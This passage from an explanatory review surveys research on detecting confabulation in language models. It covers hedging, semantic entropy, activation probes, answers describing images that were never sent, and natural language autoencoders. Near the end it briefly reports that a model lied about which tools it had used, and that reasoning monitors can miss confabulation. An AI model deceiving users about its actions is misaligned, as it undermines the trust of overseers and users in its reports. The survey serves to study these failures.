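The answers graded as not attempted were the least specific. Ellinger and colleagues took their grading instructions from SimpleQA, so a vague but true reply such as "sometime in autumn" would usually be graded as not attempted rather than wrong. A model could therefore become much vaguer whenever it lacked a fact, and comparing correct and wrong answers would hardly show it.

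### Hedging

A model can also signal doubt by hedging, which is different from being vague. Hedging lowers the confidence that the wording expresses, while vagueness makes the claim itself broader. An answer can have either without the other:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | "It was September 30." | "It was sometime in autumn." |
| Hedged | "I think it was September 30." | "It might have been sometime in autumn." |

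Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied how often models hedge without being asked how sure they are. They gave five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Human raters marked each answer as correct or wrong and noted whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

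Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The percentages in the paper imply the following numbers for both versions of the questions together:

| | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for all answers. But a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed 390 of the 518 errors, and answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance.

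A model that answers a question without a subject has to supply the subject itself. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer these questions about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models said which subject they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers.

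The figure of 75.3% probably slightly overstates the models' confidence. Sadi and colleagues grouped answers containing words such as "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers expressed mild doubt. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so the models couldn't properly answer even the complete versions.

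Gemma 4 31B gave 61% of its wrong answers without hedging, and Nemotron 3 Super gave 83%. The study shows that a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is right. The raters did not score how vague the answers were, so the results don't show whether the models became less specific when they guessed.

### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues used to look for arbitrary errors, ignores tone and detail. It relies on the idea that a model will tend to repeat a fact it has learned but will give different answers when it guesses. A common version works as follows:

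1. Ask the model the same question ten times, letting it choose its words partly at random.
2. Compare every pair of answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "March 12, 1931" and "12 March 1931" belong together.
3. Calculate the share of the answers in each group.
4. Multiply each share by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

If p is the share of answers in a group, the result is

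−Σ p log p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The result is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.30 if all ten are different.

Suppose Anton Volkov, the imaginary chemist, was born on March 12, 1931. One model learned this in training, and the other has only his name and profession. Someone asks each model ten times for Volkov's date of birth. The answers below are invented for this example.

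| | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the date | March 12, 1931 (nine times); March 12, 1913 (once) | 0.33 |
| Model that has only his name | May 4, 1928 (three times); October 9, 1931 (twice); five other dates (once each) | 1.83 |

Single answers from the two models would look equally good, since both give a full date in the same confident form. The person asking can tell that the second model is guessing only by repeating the question, and doesn't need to know Volkov's real birthday to do so.

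Semantic entropy should work best on specific guesses. If the second model wrote "He was born in the twentieth century" ten times, the score would be zero because all of its answers would mean the same thing. The generic comment on a report that the model had never seen (Answer A) would also score close to zero if the model made the same points every time. A low score can therefore mean either that the model knows the answer or that its answer is too vague to vary, so semantic entropy doesn't help to determine whether a generic answer rests on knowledge.

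The method is also slow because each question requires generating ten extra answers and comparing all 45 pairs in both directions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied it to longer texts one detail at a time. They stopped the text just before each name or date, had the model continue from there ten times, and compared the continuations.

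This worked less well on long answers than on short ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.81 on short trivia questions, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on long answers about health. One likely reason is that a sentence in a long text can often continue in several true ways. After "Other winners of the prize include", for example, ten different names could be correct.

### Wrong answers that recur

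The main limit of semantic entropy is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. It may have learned a common misconception or inferred the wrong birthplace from a person's surname. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studies a more surprising case, in which a model repeats a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

The researchers took trivia and search-engine questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, the user asked for help with a big school project. In the other, a student named Bob was taking a test that he only needed to pass. The introductions caused some new errors. On one set of questions, after the researchers removed doubtful cases, Llama 3.1 8B had 643 wrong answers and 17,180 correct ones in the school-project version.

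Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. In one example, the instruction-following version of Llama wrote that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas, when the correct answer is hydrogen chloride. Its answer had a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero.

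The same questions led to confident errors under both introductions more often than chance would predict. With certainty measured by probability, the overlap on trivia questions for the instruction-following version of Mistral was 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller 9-billion-parameter version was.

The range of 10% to 40% may be too high, because some of the answers that Simhi and colleagues marked wrong look right. They list "species richness" as a hallucination, though it is the term for the number of different species in an area. They also mark Molly Parker wrong as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, because the expected answer was June Lockhart. Lockhart played the role in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 one. A model should give answers like these with high certainty, so they would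 inflate the count of confident errors.

The errors also don't fit the gap-filling meaning of confabulation, because the models had the knowledge and failed to use it. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that a model couldn't answer, so their experiment shows that a repeated answer can be false, but it doesn't show how often a model repeats the same answer when it is filling a gap.

### Estimating knowledge before the answer

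Besides studying detail, tone and repetition in a model's output, researchers have looked for signs of missing knowledge in its activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given token (a word or part of a word) and a given layer (one stage of its processing). Researchers often train a probe, a small program that makes a prediction from an activation. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

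An early example is KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe that Gottesman and Geva (2024) introduced in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. It estimates how much a model knows about a person, place or thing before it generates any text. They gave each model a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and recorded the model's activations at the end of the name, in three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They trained the probe to predict from these activations what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each on average.

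For subjects that weren't in its training data, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The number of people who had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.25 to 0.32. Another version of the probe predicted the factual precision of whole biographies, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

KEEN's predictions also followed changes in what a model knew. Gottesman and Geva further trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the share of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly rose by 16 percentage points, and KEEN's estimate rose by 18.

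A model's activations evidently contain at least a rough indication of how much information the model has about a subject, which bears on Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection that a language model cannot detect that a fact is missing. A model could therefore learn to write more vaguely about subjects on which it has little information, although KEEN doesn't show that any model does.

There is some evidence that models use this kind of information when they hedge. Gottesman and Geva plotted two models, Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B, and for both, KEEN's estimate was lower for subjects on which the model hedged more often. This is compatible with the weak result that Sadi and colleagues found for hedging, because the two studies measured different things. A model can hedge more often on unfamiliar subjects and still leave most of its errors unhedged.

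KEEN can't identify which facts a model lacks. It might predict that 55% of a model's claims about Napoleon will be correct, but not whether the model can correctly name the military academy he attended.

The same study also suggests that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge. After the extra training on one subject, Llama 2 answered fewer questions correctly about other subjects, but KEEN's estimates for those subjects hardly changed. For 85 of these subjects, Gottesman and Geva took activations from the middle of the retrained model and passed them to a layer near the end, skipping the layers in between. This restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the facts were still present in the activations even though the model had stopped giving them in its answers.

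### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues built probes that check individual details instead of whole subjects. A probe scores each token as the model writes it, so a program can flag a doubtful name, date or citation immediately.

To train the probes, the researchers needed long answers with each detail marked as real or invented. They asked models thousands of questions about science, law, medicine, famous people and other topics. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labeled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

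In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only one token may be wrong, perhaps the final "02". The researchers therefore gave each detail the score of its most suspicious token. In a second version, they trained small additions to the language model along with the probe. This improved detection but could change what the model wrote.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with additions to the model |
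|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long answers about health | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes weren't trained on health questions from that collection, so they weren't just recognizing familiar topics. The trivia results may slightly overstate how well the probes work, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

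The amount of detail would have been little use for this task, because the prompts for the long factual answers asked for "as many specific details and examples as possible", and the answers mixed real details with invented ones. Asking the model didn't work well either. When the researchers quoted a sentence from a long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68.

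It isn't entirely clear what the probes detect. A probe trained on one model could find invented details in text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The probe uses only the activations of the model reading the text, so in these cases it can't be detecting the writing model's uncertainty. It might be detecting the reading model's knowledge of the facts, or patterns typical of invented details. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the first explanation. The simple and extended probes both worked about equally well across different kinds of detail, so they probably weren't just flagging every date or citation.

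Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the simple probe with a small neural network. They report that the AUROC for a model from the Qwen family rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long factual answers. But they give the same figures, to four decimal places, for accuracy, a different measure, so at least one set is probably a mistake. When the cut-off allowed 10% false alarms, the share of hallucinations found rose only from 69% to 70%.

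Even the best probes in the study by Obeso and colleagues made many errors. In long factual answers, the extended probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of the invented details with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In a text with 80 real details and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 invented details, miss 6 and wrongly flag 8 real ones.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. A person checked 50 details by hand and agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details.

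The probes are also less suited to detecting false connections between real things. "She joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the institution is real. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase as a hallucination in such cases, but the method mainly targets single details. Many confabulations could take this form, because a model can combine the names of real institutions that scientists usually join into a false biography.

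Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probes to stop a model from guessing. Whenever a token's score went above 0.5, the program halted the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B went from attempting 76% of the questions to attempting 19%. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%. Per 1,000 questions, that means:

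| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed about five-sixths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones. Half of the remaining answers were wrong.

Training a probe together with additions to the model sometimes had the unplanned effect of making the model more cautious. The researchers had trained the additions mainly to help detect hallucinations. In one example, the original Llama 3.3 70B recommended daily doses of several drugs for a woman who had mania shortly after giving birth. Its lithium dose was too low, and it overstated how safe the drug is during breastfeeding. The altered model gave a safer but less detailed answer. In other examples, its answer said that it couldn't confirm a name or solve a puzzle. The researchers present these examples as anecdotes,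 so it is unknown how often the altered model became vaguer, or whether it did so mainly when it lacked the facts.

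## Experiments with missing images and invented subjects

A model can get a question wrong despite having learned the answer, so researchers have also asked models about things they can't know, such as the contents of a photograph that nobody sent. Any case-specific detail in the answer must then be a guess or an invention. If models answered such questions vaguely, that would support the strong form of the claim, that detail is a good sign that an answer is grounded.

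### Describing images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, license plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions with no images and no other instructions. The best reply to "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" would be that there is no X-ray.

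The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted replies that did neither as "mirages", their term for answers that describe an image the model never received. They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Most reached 90% to 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data".

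The invented answers could be very specific:

| Question about a missing image | Invented answers |
|---|---|
| What is the license plate number? | BYR 3342, from Texas (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| How many people are in the crowd? | Ninety-eight (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| What tissue is on this slide? | Kidney, with its filtering units (GPT-5); heart muscle, with branching fibers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Which celestial object is this? | Mars (Gemini 3 Pro); Saturn (GPT-4.1); the Moon (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

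Asadi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behavior. The mirage rate doesn't measure detail, so a reply of "It's a simple fracture" would also count as a mirage. The experiment shows that models often answered and that some answers were richly detailed, but it doesn't show what share had that much detail.

In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Each prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and they included heart attacks and skin cancer. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" of the user's own scan, and people who ask for one often have a reason to worry.

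### Newer models and stricter instructions

OpenAI ran a similar test by removing all the images from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts from scientific papers. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), a Chinese-language version of OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, reports that the company's earlier model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Later models did worse, although the tests may not be identical. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months afterward, separates prompts with strict rules about answer format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The table shows how often each model attempted an answer without the image.

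| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes the high rate for GPT-5.2 partly to the strict rules, because a model can't report a missing image and also output only an integer. That would explain the difference between 54.0% and 88.8%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54.0% under lenient rules. Strict rules also make the answers a poor test of vagueness, because an integer is specific whether or not the model had a chart to read it from.

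In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. They paired each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. The models answered questions with a black or wrong image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Three-quarters of the cases had such an image, so the models answered about 76% to 100% of the questions they should have declined.

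This test is probably too harsh in one respect. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia but attaches another patient's X-ray, the model may have no way to know it is the wrong one. An answer based on that X-ray would be grounded in the image the model received.

### Whether invented descriptions look different

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues report "no noticeable differences" between visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and ones they wrote without it. This is the paper's most important result for the strong form. If so, detail would be equally common in grounded and invented descriptions, and therefore not evidence for either.

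However, Asadi and colleagues do not describe comparing the descriptions blind or measuring how specific they are. Their finding seems to come from reading the outputs, and a careful measurement might show a difference that readers miss.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues provide a partial check in *Mirage Probes* (2026). They asked two openly available models the same questions with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labeled its answer with the image "mirage-like", because the image had apparently made little difference. If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labeled its answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They then tested whether a simple program could distinguish the two kinds of answer by their words alone.

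The program was right 45% to 67% of the time on pairs of answers to different wordings of the same question about the same image, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 67% to 82% of the time when the answers came from different questions, but there it could have used differences in topic. So the words gave little indication of whether an answer depended on the image. The test doesn't settle whether invented descriptions look different, though, because the models had the image for every answer the program classified.

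Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen in training, it scored higher than all the leading models in the comparison, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The researchers found its written explanations comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. Since the model couldn't process images, every visual finding in its explanations must have come from patterns in the questions and answers.

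### Right answers without the image

Ungrounded answers are often right, as Answer A was. Asadi and colleagues tested leading models on standard benchmarks with and without the images. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of them. Random guessing would score about 20% on the first two and 25% on the third.

| | GPT-5.1, without → with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with images |
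|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44% → 62% | 45% → 64% | 32% → 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44% → 66% | 49% → 66% | 38% → 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 48% → 76% | 50% → 68% | 45% → 81% |

The researchers say accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. By their counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks, where the images added 37 and 40 percentage points. But all nine scores without images are well above chance.

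Some of these answers may have come from memory. The benchmarks are public, so a model could have learned their questions and answers in training, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark. A recalled answer would rest on knowledge, but the model's description of the image would still be invented.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told about the missing image reasons more conservatively and uses fewer of the hidden patterns in the questions. However, the added instruction also called for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than the mention of the missing image.

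### Why a model might supply the missing image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train these models. A training example consists of an image, a question and the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best possible model that uses it by exactly

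I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. It can be very small. Suppose the training data contains 100 photographs with the question "What color is the banana?", and the answer is yellow for 95 and green for 5. A model that reads every photograph correctly can reach a loss of zero, but one that ignores the photographs and always gives yellow a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.29 bits. If four colors were equally common, the loss from ignoring the photographs would average 2 bits, so training would favor using them much more strongly.

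The image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points in the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so their argument about predictable answers applies much better to some fields than to others.

They also point out that ordinary training examples always include a suitable image, so the loss says nothing about how to respond without one. They suppose that the model then answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

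p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q)

Here a is an answer, q is the question and v is a possible image. The term p̂(v | q) is how likely that image is, given the question, in the model's training data. The sum is over all possible images.

Averaging over images in this way would explain why the inventions are specific. If 40% of the tissue slides in the training data show kidney and 30% show heart muscle, a model that follows the formula and samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities will output "kidney" about 40% of the time and "heart muscle" about 30% of the time. It will output "some kind of tissue" only if answers that vague are common in its training data.

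Ahmed and colleagues use the same idea to explain the bias toward disease. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question may show an illness. This explanation fits the diagnoses from Gemini 3 Pro, but they didn't check it against any model's training images. They also assume that models follow the averaging formula, whereas they prove the result about the loss.

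### Training a model to decline

If the explanation is right, adding training examples with missing or wrong images should reduce mirages. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a training method called TIDE. In the first stage, the model learns to match a question to its correct image among five candidates. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, each paired with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer the question when given the correct image and to respond that it can't when given any of the others.

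Applying TIDE to ten openly available models, some more than once, produced 15 trained versions. On 1,000 new questions, the share of black or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with a wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
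| Mirages with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failures to answer with the correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remaining mirages mostly involved images that closely resembled the right one. As a side effect, models sometimes declined to answer when they had the correct image, and how often they did so varied greatly between runs. One version of InternVL3-8B produced mirages only 2.9% of the time, but when it had the correct image, it failed to answer 44.3% of questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

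These rates are approximate. A language model classified the replies using captions of the images, and a check against 420 human labels showed that the model counted too many as mirages.

To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using only the second stage:

| Training examples | Mirages with black or wrong images |
|---|---|
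| None (original model) | 44.7% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% |
| Correct, black and wrong images | 6.1% |

The second row is good evidence for their explanation. After more training on only correct images, the model almost never declined to answer. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't help either, apparently because it also had to learn that an image could be missing or wrong.

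The evidence for the first stage is weaker. The researchers prove that one way of comparing correct and wrong images would rule out a model that ignores images, but TIDE uses a different one. When they trained a model with the comparison from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

TIDE teaches a model to decline by stating that the image doesn't support an answer, which is a clearer sign of missing knowledge than vagueness would be. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

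### Questions about things that don't exist

Researchers can also ensure that a model can't know the answer by using questions about invented concepts. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), thirteen models from four families wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts they had made up in 17 college subjects, and marked one of the four options as correct. A question might ask which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist. The models then answered their own questions and one another's.

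In half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a paragraph explaining its concept, then based the question on that paragraph. The models answering these questions never saw the paragraph. The researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions. The table shows how often the chosen option was marked as correct.

| | Questions written directly | Questions based on a paragraph |
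|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers | 35% | 55% |
| The models, when they answered | 54% | 86% |

Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. For most of the models, the "correct" option was the longest in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. But neither always choosing the longest option nor choosing the one with the most predictable wording would have reached 86% agreement.

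Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts. Zhou and colleagues think models trained on similar text extend it to new subjects in similar ways. Several older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance, so size alone doesn't explain the effect.

When the researchers asked directly, the models could often identify that a paragraph described a fictional concept. They were much less likely to choose "this concept doesn't exist" when it was an option in a multiple-choice question. A model can therefore give a specific answer about a subject despite having some indication that the subject is invented.

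### Specific in form, generic in content

In another version of the experiment, the questions were about stories that nobody had written. One question was what message was hidden in an antique locket that Sarah found in the basement. The options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and an apology, with the secret code marked as the answer. Models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on story questions written directly and 58% on those based on a story.

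"A secret code" looks like a detail from one particular story, but it would suit almost any story about a hidden message. A reader who sees only one such answer may take it as a sign that the model has information about the story, and may become even more confident if a second model gives a similar answer. But the answers may match only because both models have learned what such stories usually contain.

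Invented details can change from one answer to the next. One question from Asadi and colleagues was about a newspaper whose image was missing. Gemini 3 Pro gave the newspaper's language as Spanish and named the real papers *El Financiero* and *El País*, but with a different reasoning setting it gave the language as Chinese. The three chatbots that gave a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation each gave a different one. These names and titles are plausible, but which one appears can be arbitrary. A few examples can't show how often invented names and references follow this pattern.

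A comparison with and without the source should expose both repeated and arbitrary inventions. Ahmed and colleagues define the "evidence advantage" of an image v for an answer a to a question q as

log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, no image)

This score is like the earlier formula for how much an output depends on the case, except that it removes the source instead of averaging over similar cases. Suppose a model names a fiddle-leaf fig 40% of the time when asked about a missing photograph of a plant, and equally often when given a photograph of a cactus. The score is then zero, and the name is no evidence of what the photograph shows. If the model mentions a torn leaf 32% of the time with a particular photograph and 1% of the time without it, the score is 5, using base-2 logarithms.

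As with the earlier formula, a high score doesn't show that the answer is correct. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, or many repeated answers to estimate them from.

### From these tests to ordinary use

A model with a high mirage rate in a test can still invent only a small share of its image descriptions in ordinary use, because people usually attach the image. Suppose one upload in 100 fails, and a model always answers when the image arrives. If it also answers 87% of the time when the image is missing, about 9 in every 1,000 of its answers describe a missing image. If it answers only 9% of the time when the image is missing, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's test, about 1 in 1,000 do. In both cases, the reader can be fairly sure that the model received the image because uploads rarely fail, not because the description is detailed.

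Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through the interfaces that software developers use. They found that the companies' chat apps pointed out a missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the mirage rates back to similar levels. A program that adds such a line automatically could therefore keep the user from noticing a failed upload.

OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, even though GPT-5.2 Thinking answered far more questions about missing charts. The 1.6% also includes behavior such as lying about which tools the model had used, so it isn't a rate of confabulation. It depends on automated monitors that read the model's reasoning, and these could miss confabulation when the reasoning shows no trace of doubt.

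## Written explanations of a model's internal activations

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a way to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a probe reduces it to a score. The paragraphs mix broad claims with names and quotations. Many of the claims are about a passage the model has just read, so researchers can check them and compare how often general and detailed claims are right.

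### From an activation to words and back

The method uses a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which consists of two altered copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the copies as follows:

1. The original model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
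2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets describing it. It never receives the passage.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and calculates an activation from it.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the two activations. The smaller the distance, the higher the verbalizer's reward.
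5. Training adjusts both copies, and the process repeats with new passages.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that produced the mean activation for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they told to list what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes the style of a formal chronicle and predicts the rest of the name "Joseon". During later training, a penalty keeps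 the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from these summaries, but the reward does not measure whether a description is true.

### Accuracy at each level of detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each description into claims and checked them against the passage. Some claims were about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records". Others named a specific person or thing, such as a Korean historical figure called Jungjong. The most detailed claims included supposed quotations.

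The passages supported claims about themes more often than specific claims. Other researchers, who later trained their own NLAs, report that for Anthropic's NLAs, the passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

Broad statements are easier to get right, but the gap still counts against the strong form of the claim, since a reader of these descriptions should trust a detailed statement less than a general one. Still, the verbalizer was probably getting some of its details from the activation, because a blind guess at a name or a quotation would almost never be right.

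Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. The verbalizer had named a real work on the right subject, but the passage did not name that source. Other false claims were less closely related. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, shows a description that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. The announcement recommends reading the descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

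Repetition is another clue. When the researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a passage, claims in the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This resembles asking a model the same question ten times, except that each description comes from a different activation. Themes probably recur more often than details, so the two clues may overlap.

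### Telling similar passages apart

A verbalizer could get most themes right by writing text that fits many passages. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 658 pairs of closely related passages. For each pair, they wrote a question whose answer differs between the two passages. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice in the first and Bob in the second.

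A judge model then answered the question from a description alone, choosing between the two answers. The researchers compared the probability it gave to the correct answer when it had the passage's own description and when it had the description of the other passage:

log [p(correct answer | own description) / p(correct answer | other description)]

They call this the hard-negative separation. If both descriptions mention only that someone lent a book, the score is zero. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 80% with the right description and 20% with the wrong one, the score is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms.)

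Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three openly available models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B). The separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats at the start of the reward-based training to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates, so the descriptions were becoming less generic. The table converts the average logarithms into typical probabilities for the correct answer. Without a description, the judge was at chance (50%).

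| | Start of training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage's own description | 60–67% | 68–82% |
| With the other passage's description | 22–32% | 8–20% |

Most of the rise in the separation came from the second row. This is partly because raising a probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 nats, while lowering one toward zero can subtract an unlimited amount.

Over the same period, the share of claims that the passage contradicted or did not support also rose. An index combining this share with the number of writing faults correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but they used different models and a different judge.

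Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The last column shows how often the judge could use a description to pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Model that the NLA describes | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
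| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

More than three-quarters of the claims failed the check, yet the descriptions nearly always contained enough information to identify what came next.

### How a false detail can carry information

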